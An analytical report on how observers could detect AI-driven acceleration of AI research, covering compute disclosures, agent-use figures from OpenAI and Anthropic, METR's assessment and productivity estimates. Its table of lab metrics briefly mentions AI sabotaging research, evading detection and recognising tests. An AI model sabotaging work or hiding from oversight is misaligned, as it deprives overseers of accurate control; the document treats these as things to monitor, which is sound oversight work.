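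Companies could publish how they divide their compute. Compute allocation is one of three measurements that Anthropic proposes AI laboratories share, and Anthropic has provided a snapshot of its own figures. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want companies to log every computing job and disclose the totals. In their illustration, capability research takes 66% of compute in normal times and 20% during an agreed slowdown. The totals depend on how a company labels each job, and many experiments could count as either capability or safety research.

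### Spending on compute and staff

If AI systems took over researchers' work, a company would probably spend more on compute for every dollar it spent on staff. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest tracking the capital share of research spending. In simplified form:

capital share = research compute ÷ (research compute + research staff)

A company that spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on research staff has a capital share of 75%. The share can also rise for reasons unrelated to automation. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. If this company's bill for the same chips rose by 30%, its capital share would rise to about 80%, even if its staff worked exactly as before.

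Securities filings are the best public source for such figures, because a company that misleads investors risks prosecution and lawsuits. They also appear fairly quickly. Anthropic filed its third-quarter 2026 results on 2 November, about a month after the quarter ended. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure in that quarter at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

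Press reports put Anthropic's compute spending at about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6 billion in the second. Spending more than tripled in six months, whereas growth of fourfold a year would only have doubled it. An alarm set to detect growth faster than fourfold a year would have gone off. But Anthropic's annualised revenue also rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, so customer demand could explain the increase in spending.

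Company accounts also group together costs that observers need to separate. Epoch AI divides AI companies' spending into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, but it cannot separate out staff costs for Anthropic. Alphabet's accounts cover search, advertising and cloud services as well as DeepMind.

Staff numbers are easier to follow. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could estimate the number of researchers from public sources, and large companies can't easily hide job adverts or stop people updating their online profiles. The estimates are still poor, though. Press reports and market research firms have given totals for OpenAI's headcount that differ by a factor of about two, and it is hard to tell what someone does from a job title such as "member of technical staff".

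The bigger difficulty is that self-acceleration could increase or reduce hiring. A company might need fewer researchers if AI replaced them, or want more if AI made each one more productive. A hiring freeze could also mean that money was short. Headcount is mainly useful for ruling out another explanation for faster progress, since a company that doubled its research staff might have sped up for that reason alone.

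### Papers that do not appear

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred a secret bomb project from missing physics papers, but he knew how many papers to expect. AI companies have long held back research that might help competitors, so a lack of papers from them is close to normal. Outsiders can't tell from the missing papers why a company isn't publishing, so a company whose AI was rapidly improving itself would not need to disguise its silence.

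Counting papers may become even less useful as AI makes them easier to write. In August 2026, 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use, up from 4% in April. A company could publish more papers while keeping its most important methods secret.

Observers would learn more by following particular people and topics, as Flyorov did. If every specialist in training methods at one company stopped publishing while colleagues in other fields continued, secrecy about a specific advance would be a plausible explanation. Observers might need a year to notice the change, because researchers publish irregularly, and it would not show whether people or AI had made the advance.

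### Results from unreleased models

In October 2026 the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof that the 3SUM hypothesis is false. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Standard methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and the hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent below 2 by a fixed amount. The new method lowers it to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

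This kind of result can become public before the model does. It sets a minimum for Anthropic's internal capability, because the company must have had a model capable of the proof by early October. Kaplan's charts, described by the Chinese AI news site 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), include three internal models from August, September and November 2026. Anthropic had released none of them by 4 December, so the August model had gone unreleased for at least three months. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

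A famous proof found with AI is still weak evidence of the pace of AI progress. Observers do not know how many other problems the model failed to solve or how much computing power it used. Ability in mathematics may also not carry over to choosing good experiments in AI research. Credits can be vague, too. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis was found "working with Claude", according to its author, whom Simon Willison quotes, but that name covers many models, released and unreleased.

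A series of such results would be more useful than one. Observers could record when an internal model first solved a problem and when a released model first solved one of similar difficulty, and use the gap to estimate the release lag. They would need fresh problems, because later models may have learned the published proof during training.

The strongest evidence of this kind would be a result in AI research itself, such as a training method that an AI system devised and that outsiders could test on a small model. It would show both that methods had improved and that AI had made the improvement, though outsiders would still have to judge whether the result was typical. Companies have the most reason to keep such results secret, so a lack of published examples would be little evidence that none exist.

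### Statements by people inside

Staff may recognise an acceleration before outsiders can measure it, and their public statements are free to collect. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Axios also called the announcement "a positioning play", since Anthropic has built its reputation on warning about AI.

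Clark's forecast is weak evidence of a current acceleration, because Anthropic's leaders often give such warnings. A similar warning would be stronger evidence if it came from a long-time sceptic, for whom it would be unusual, or from an employee who gave up valuable shares to make it.

Open letters have similar limits. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies to let staff raise concerns about AI risks without retaliation. Many signatures may show that concern is widespread, but people can sign for political or ethical reasons without having seen new evidence. A specific claim, such as that a company's AI systems found most of its training improvements in the last quarter, is more useful because a regulator can then ask for the records. Confidentiality agreements and fear of losing their jobs discourage employees from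 making such claims.

### Which signs carry weight

The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence above. The last column rates how well each sign, on its own, distinguishes self-acceleration from other explanations.

| Sign | Change under self-acceleration | Who can see it | Delay | Innocent cause | How easily a company could hide it | Value alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, data centres and power | Faster growth | Outside analysts | Weeks to six months | Customer demand | Hard to hide the total, easier to hide who uses it | Weak |
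| Training compute of each model | Uncertain, and possibly lower for the same ability | Company, some regulators | Often never published | Better methods found by people | Easily | Weak |
| Split of compute | More for research and AI agents | Company, customers in part | Days for service limits, otherwise unknown | A large planned training run | Easily, by relabelling jobs | Moderate |
| Compute spending relative to staff | Higher ratio | Investors and the public | One to three months | Higher chip prices | Hard to falsify, easy to blur | Weak |
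| Headcount and hiring | Could go either way | Anyone | Months | Budget changes | With difficulty | Very weak |
| Fewer publications | More secrecy about methods | Anyone | Up to a year | Commercial rivalry | No need to hide it | Very weak |
| Results from unreleased models | More of them, especially in AI research | Anyone, if published | Weeks to months | A decision to seek publicity | Easily | Moderate, or strong for a tested training method |
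| Statements and open letters | More specific warnings | Anyone | Unpredictable | Publicity, politics or long-held beliefs | In part, through confidentiality agreements | Weak, or strong with documents |

A tested training method that an AI system devised could justify urgent questions on its own, and so could an insider's specific claim, if documents support it. The other signs help mainly by ruling out alternative explanations.

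A calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a company's benchmark scores have begun to rise faster. Observers give a 10% chance that the main cause is AI's own work, 40% that people found a better method and 50% that the company added compute. They then learn that the company's total compute has stayed on trend, which they would expect 60% of the time under self-acceleration, 80% of the time if people found a better method and 10% of the time if the company added compute. The company then publicly credits its AI systems with a large and specific training improvement, which observers would expect 50% of the time under self-acceleration and 10% of the time otherwise.

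| What observers have learned | Self-acceleration | Better method found by people | More compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores are rising faster | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Total compute is on trend | 14% | 74% | 12% |
| AI gets credit for a large training improvement | 45% | 48% | 7% |

The compute data nearly rule out extra hardware as the explanation for the improvement, but most of that probability shifts to the explanation that people found a new method. Observers need evidence of who made the improvement before they can consider self-acceleration about as likely as a human discovery.

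Anthropic in late 2026 would not pass the second step. Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, but the company's compute spending had also grown unusually fast. Small training runs would not rule out compute as the cause, because the extra chips may have run thousands of experiments that led to better methods. To identify the cause, outsiders would need to know how much of the new compute went to research and whether people or AI systems designed the experiments.

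## How companies measure the share of research done by AI

A company can often find out whether people or AI systems designed its experiments, because its agents leave logs, its code repositories record who made each change, and somebody approves each large training run. Chan and colleagues describe 14 metrics that a company could collect from these records, tests of its models and questions to its staff. They also judge how feasible each metric is and how sensitive the information would be.

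| Group | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | A main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 1. AI's scores on AI research tasks | High | Low | Real research is messier |
| | 2. Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate | Results depend on the tasks and the people |
| | 3. How often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Does not show whether AI would try |
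| | 4. Tests for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour | High | Low to moderate | Models may recognise a test |
| | 5. Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Does not identify the cause |
| Surveys | 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low | Answers are subjective |
| | 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | Staff may understate it |
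| Operations | 8. How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Priorities change too |
| | 9. Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Reviewers miss some defects |
| | 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | AI may avoid detection |
| Organisation | 11. Number of researchers and spread of performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Hiring changes for other reasons |
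| | 12. Division of compute between activities | Moderate to high | High | Companies label work differently |
| | 13. Compute's share of research spending | High | Moderate | Chip prices affect it |
| | 14. What AI may do without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the rules |

Several of these metrics concern human control of the research more than its pace. The fall in compute needed for a given score (metric 5) is the most direct measure of progress for a warning of self-acceleration, but it depends on the scale at which a company measures it. In one comparison that Chan and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

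Metric 7 measures AI's part in high-stakes decisions, which people have been slowest to hand over. Whenever staff approve a large training run, they could record on a short form whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. The metric rates high for sensitivity because the answers would reveal a company's strategy. The answers also would not show whether the decisions were good.

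Time-tracking software (metric 8) could use AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. If researchers moved from writing code and designing experiments to instructing agents and reviewing their output, that would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss work done away from the screen, such as thinking on a walk, and employees might reasonably object to being monitored.

For compute (metric 12), it is useful to compare the AI that a company runs for its own staff with the AI it runs for customers. If both triple, the company may just be growing, but if only internal use triples, automation is a more likely explanation. Shares of compute also depend heavily on which research is counted. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute went to safety research, or about 12% if only AI-driven research is counted.

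Changes to a list of what AI may do without approval (metric 14) have dates, so an observer could see when a company first let AI start a large training run on its own. But a company might grant exceptions freely, or its staff might approve every request without reading it.

Chan and colleagues warn that many of the metrics lag, because they record automation that has already happened. Companies also have reasons to skew the figures, for example if they fear that high figures will lead to regulation.

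### OpenAI's figures for agent use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, reports how much its researchers use coding agents. In mid-August, the research organisation ran 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, agents ran for less total time than staff worked. The median researcher by agent use used more than $600 of AI output a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that would be more than $150,000 and $1.75 million, respectively.

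OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The figures cover most but not all agent use.

The ratio of 3.1 counts an hour of running time the same whether the agent fixes a serious bug or pursues a dead end, so it doesn't show that agents did 76% of the research (3.1 parts out of every 4.1). If a new model finished the same jobs in half the time, the ratio would fall to about 1.6 even though AI was doing just as much. The dollar figures have a similar weakness, since a price cut would lower them without any change in use.

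OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring of training runs and experiments, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. However, OpenAI measured these categories in tokens, and a decision about what to study next may take one page while the code to carry it out takes hundreds. Planning could therefore remain a small fraction even if AI were making the important choices.

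The success figures are better evidence of how much people still contribute. An AI classifier examined tasks whose outcome it could establish and estimated how long each would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A steep fall in that share would be a useful warning, because it would mean that agents no longer had to wait for people. The measure would be even more useful if OpenAI counted small corrections separately from interventions that saved a failing task.

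On this evidence, OpenAI believes it has built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Other signs in the disclosure are consistent with a change in daily work. Researchers now post fewer questions in a main technical support channel, and one team has stopped holding help sessions. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown.

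Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. This doesn't show that Anthropic had automated twice as much as OpenAI, because Anthropic's figure covers interactive agents and employees in general, while OpenAI's covers total agent running time in its research organisation.

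### Anthropic's 26% and the scale behind it

Anthropic has also tried to measure the share of research that AI leads, using a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Economists study automation using O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its tasks for computer scientists are too broad to show which parts of AI research a model can do, so Epoch AI listed more than sixty narrower ones in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It rated current AI on each task from 0 to 5.

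| Level | AI's part in the task | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Does everything |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Does most of the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
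| 5 | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Anthropic published its results on 17 September 2026, a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). In August, 26% of its AI research work had reached level 4, up from less than 1% in February (吕, 2026, *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*). More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none of the measured work was at level 5. In Anthropic's example of level 4, a data pipeline fails overnight, and an engineer gives Claude the report and tells it to fix the pipeline. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline and describes what it did.

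Anthropic acknowledges that the border between levels 3 and 4 is partly a matter of judgment, and that comparing companies would require a common method. Epoch AI calls its own ratings subjective too. A task list based on human work may also go out of date, since AI systems might not need to write each other memos and might make progress in ways no human researcher would.

Steady progress could produce the jump from 1% to 26% in six months, even though it looks like an acceleration. Suppose that tasks are spread along the scale in a bell curve, and that the curve moves up at a constant speed. At first, only its upper end is above the border of level 4. If the share above the border rises from 1% to 26% in six months, it will reach about 85% in the next six months and nearly 100% in the six after that. The share rises by 25 points, then 59, then 15, although AI has improved at the same rate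 throughout. To tell whether automation was speeding up, observers would need the share at every level each month, not just the share above one border.

Google's main published figure is the share of its new code generated by AI. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in early 2026 that this share was 50%, but most programmers at Google do not work on AI research. Google DeepMind has also described individual contributions by AI. For example, its agent for improving algorithms, AlphaEvolve, proposed a circuit design that Google built into its next generation of AI chips. Neither the code figure nor these individual contributions show what share of DeepMind's research is done by AI.

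### Why a high share need not mean high speed

Amdahl's law can be written as a formula. If AI makes a fraction *a* of the work go *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *a*) + *a* ÷ *s*)

| Fraction of the work that AI speeds up (*a*) | That work goes 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
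| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 9.2 | 100 |

Speeding up 26% of the work tenfold makes research as a whole only about 1.3 times as fast. At the other end of the table, a rise in AI's share from 90% to 99% looks modest in a report but raises the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 100 times. Chan and colleagues warn that when AI takes over the last task people still do, progress could speed up dramatically with hardly any change in the metrics.

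In the formula, *a* is a fraction of the time the work took before AI. A reported share, such as Anthropic's 26%, is not the same as *a* because it describes the work a company does now, including jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, such jobs made up 27% of the work that Claude assisted.

A hypothetical project shows how AI can do a large share of the work without speeding it up much. The project used to take 100 hours, including 30 of coding, and AI now makes coding ten times faster. With coding this fast, the team also orders extra charts and tools that would have taken another 120 hours to code by hand. Measured by how long it would have taken without AI, the work now totals 220 hours, and AI does 150 of them, or 68%. But the project still takes 85 hours, 70 for other work and 15 for coding. If the extras add nothing to the result, the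 team is only 1.18 times as fast, even though it could truthfully report that AI does two-thirds of its work.

A reported share can also leave out much of AI's effect. Anthropic's 26% excludes the roughly 64% of work at level 3, where AI does large parts under close direction. Suppose work at level 4 goes ten times faster, work at level 3 goes 1.5 times faster and the remaining 10% is unchanged. The overall speedup is then 1 ÷ (0.026 + 0.427 + 0.10), or about 1.8 times. If work at level 3 goes twice as fast instead, the overall speedup is about 2.2 times. The overall speedup therefore depends mostly on how much AI helps with work that the 26% leaves out.

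A result just under 2 would fit Anthropic's own conclusion that month. In its August risk report, described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases and that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a similar estimate by METR, based on the quality of the models, of roughly twice the earlier pace.

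### What eight times as much code implies

Code is easy to count, so companies often report it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used this figure to estimate the change in researchers' total output. Assuming each line was as useful as before, every standard economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

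The argument depends on how far code can replace other work. Suppose that researchers once spent half their time coding, and that each project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work, so they would complete twice as many projects and write twice as much code. Kwa points out that a strict bottleneck like this limits how much code output can rise. An eightfold rise therefore means either that researchers have found ways to use code in place of other work, or that much of the new code is worth less than the old. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, leans towards the second explanation. It guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value.

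*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* separates AI's effect on labour from its effect on the pace of research, because compute also limits progress. It defines a fivefold acceleration of labour as AI help worth as much to a company as having its employees work five times faster.

Estimates differ widely on how much labour must speed up to double the pace of progress. Tadepalli's simple model, with compute held fixed, implies about 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5. Anthropic thought the gain would have to be roughly ten times what it observed, which suggests about 40, since its staff had reported a fourfold gain. A reported fivefold gain would be alarming under the lowest estimate but unremarkable under the highest. Companies could narrow the range by publishing how research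 output changed when compute grew but staff and tools did not.

Human review may become the slow part of research. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention was already the bottleneck for agents' output, and that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any moment in August, and they took over a billion actions that month. Automatic checks blocked about 0.002%, or some 20,000. Other software flagged about 100,000 conversations a week and, after filtering, passed about 50 of them to human reviewers. A company under competitive pressure could speed up its research by reviewing less, which would raise its reported share of work at level 5 even if its models had not improved.

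### How far to trust what staff report

Surveys are cheap to run and cover kinds of work that logs don't record. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI made them a median of three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gap makes sense if people use AI for many extra tasks of little importance. Answers to a question about "productivity" can therefore differ widely depending on whether respondents think of speed or value.

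An earlier Anthropic survey of heavy users found a median gain of 2 and a mean of over 3, according to wunan, a commenter on LessWrong. A few very high answers can raise the mean a long way, and it is hard to know whether the people who gave them have found a better way to work or are just more enthusiastic.

METR (2026) also reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its objections included the small sample, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic framed them, and the general difficulty people have in judging gains from AI accurately. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that research could accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it.

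In early 2025, METR ran a controlled trial in which sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. They took 19% longer with it, yet afterwards still believed it had saved them about 20%. The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, but it remains good evidence that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

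Respondents to METR's 2026 survey estimated in retrospect that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. The trial's developers, working at about that time, effectively worked at 0.84 times their normal speed. The comparison is loose because the two groups were different people doing different work, but it suggests that the survey answers are too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because running the trial had made them more careful or because AI helped less with their work.

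Respondents to METR's survey put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. As with time horizons, a constant exaggeration would not distort the rate of growth. But people probably exaggerate more when a tool is new or when everyone around them is praising it, and they may stop counting a gain once they are used to it.

METR repeated its trial with newer tools and got results more favourable to AI. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though the margins of error included no effect. In February 2026 METR announced that it would change the design. In its notice, quoted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR explained that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. It had also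 cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who signed up, and it could not reliably measure time spent on a task when someone ran several agents at once.

The refusals probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose AI makes half of all developers twice as fast and the other half 1.1 times as fast, so the average speedup is 1.55 times. If four-fifths of the first group refuse to give up AI for the trial, the average among the remaining developers is 1.25 times. This method therefore becomes less able to measure how much AI helps people as they depend on it more.

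Wilmers and colleagues followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This method doesn't rely on employees' impressions, but employees may adopt a tool just when they have a project that suits it. A company could instead give a random half of its teams a new internal model a month before the rest and compare the results. Nobody would have to work without AI. The trial would measure only the gain from one model to the next, but if three models in a row each made teams 1.2 times as productive, together they would make teams about 1.7 times as productive. A company in a close race may be unwilling to make half its teams wait a month for its best model.

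## What internal data show about the speed of progress

Agent logs and staff surveys describe how researchers work. To tell whether the models themselves are improving faster, outsiders need a company's own test results, including those for unreleased models. Outsiders got two kinds of evidence in November and December 2026, when METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on confidential records, and OpenAI and Anthropic each published several years of pretraining loss figures.

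### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study was a high-access assessment, in which outsiders see confidential company data on agreed terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes METR's own list, which also includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica points out, so it relied on the company's scores for those models.

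The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval does not account for the choice of analysis method, and other methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

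Anthropic's own estimate was similar. The public version of its August risk report put the speed-up below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The difference between the two versions matters because, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had made a doubling its early-warning threshold, and its July models had plausibly crossed it.

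METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster, but it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Researchers described "signs of life", but AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. The 80% therefore mainly reflects how much AI helps people who still direct the work. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

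Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind these judgments, so outsiders must judge how far to trust the people who saw it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR therefore seems to have changed its mind because of what it saw, which is some evidence that the redacted material is persuasive. But not everyone at Anthropic agreed about the cause of the acceleration. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes, one called hiring the biggest factor, another ranked it among the two biggest, and a third favoured an explanation that the public version gives only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

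### How the trend looks without internal models

A single jump in scores can look like a faster pace of progress. Suppose a company's scores normally rise by 15 points a year. Halfway through one year it produces a model 10 points above the trend, and then the old pace resumes. Its scores rise by 25 points that year, 1.7 times the usual amount.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview may have been an unusually large model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of its scores, cites leaked information that it belonged to a new tier larger than Opus, previously Anthropic's largest. If Anthropic used an unusual amount of compute to train it, progress could slow again once compute returned to its trend. METR's finding about training compute counts against this explanation, but it may only mean that compute did not keep growing faster, which would not rule out one unusually large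 model.

The internal models are the best evidence of a lasting change in the pace of progress. An earlier estimate, published with one of Anthropic's smaller models, put progress at about 1.7 times the old pace, and the newer internal models raised that estimate to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks they rule out a one-time jump followed by progress at the old pace.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, used Claude to redraw METR's chart in several ways. Two of the internal models share their dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. At the new trend of about 29 points a year, that is worth three weeks of progress. dprkay takes them to be versions of the same underlying models, in which case they add little independent evidence.

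dprkay then fitted a line that jumps at Mythos Preview and also becomes steeper. It matched the data quite well with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Researchers need time to make use of a new model, so dprkay also tried a version in which the slope changes ten weeks after an early form of Mythos Preview appeared, and got 1.69. With the Mythos models left out, Anthropic's scores rise by almost 35 points a year. This pace can't last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the Mythos models, whose scores rise by 27 to 29. dprkay suspects that the smaller models are partly catching up by learning from the output of the larger ones.

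| Analysis | Later pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's public and internal models | 1.9 times |
| METR, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Earlier estimate, before the newest internal models | about 1.7 times |
| dprkay, a jump and a steeper slope | 1.63 times |
| dprkay, the same with a ten-week delay | 1.69 times |

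dprkay concludes that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2. On this reading, Anthropic sped up less than METR's straight line suggests over the year as a whole, but it is still speeding up.

### Whether Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic sped up but doubts that AI was the cause. When the best public scores began to rise faster in 2024, nearly all of the change came from OpenAI, which had just introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, by a similar factor of about two, and the change is visible in public models. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should have a different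 cause, when it could be the same large-scale reinforcement learning arriving a year later.

This would also help explain why METR got only 1.4 when it included other developers. OpenAI's faster progress began during METR's earlier period, so including OpenAI makes the earlier pace look faster and the change smaller.

The timing fits less well, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break in METR's chart. The explanation therefore works only if there was a second, larger expansion of reinforcement learning later that year. METR could check this better than nostalgebraist could, because it saw data on reinforcement learning and the compute used for it. METR may partly agree with the explanation, since it thinks causes other than AI helped start the acceleration and credits AI mainly with keeping the pace high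 a year later.

The disagreement then depends on whether a faster pace takes growing effort to sustain. If improvements become harder to find, a one-time change in training would give a burst of progress that fades, and something else must have kept Anthropic moving quickly. If reinforcement learning opened up a long series of improvements, the pace could stay high without more help from AI. OpenAI's scores kept rising at about the new rate for almost two years, which gives nostalgebraist some support, but OpenAI was also adding staff and compute throughout that period.

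Tests that reinforcement learning does not target could help separate the two explanations. When Epoch AI studied the 2024 speed-up, an index built from WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and companies had not trained them much for such conditions. If Anthropic's speed-up came only from reinforcement learning, its models' progress on a test like this should again have accelerated little, whereas it should have sped up too if AI was improving every part of the research.

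### From a doubled pace to researchers ten times as fast

If METR is right about the cause, AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates the size of this speedup by working backwards from METR's result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material.

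Cotra measures progress by effective compute. Training compute did not start to grow faster, so better methods must have supplied all of the extra progress. Suppose methods normally account for a share *s* of progress, measured in factors of ten. Then:

required speed-up in methods = 1 + 1 ÷ *s*

If methods normally account for half of progress, they must now improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If they account for two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. This step also assumes that the AECI rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute.

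Better methods depend on researchers and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental compute. If experimental compute stays on its old trend, a twofold speed-up in discovery requires four times as much labour, and a threefold one requires nine times as much.

Finally, Cotra assumes that ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra judges, without a calculation, that after several months this raises the necessary speed-up of researchers from 4–9 times to about ten times, and says that it could be substantially more or less.

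The tenfold speed-up covers thinking and reading as well as coding. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a similar gain of about twelve times. But METR considered an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff weak evidence, and informal reports are probably weaker. In April 2026 Redwood Research thought even a fourfold speed-up at Anthropic was very unlikely.

The result depends heavily on how fast Anthropic is really progressing. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to different speeds, assuming that methods normally account for half of progress. It leaves out the adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

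| Overall pace compared with before | AI causes half of the increase | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 times | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 times | 3.6 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| 2.8 times | 7.8 | 15 | 21 |

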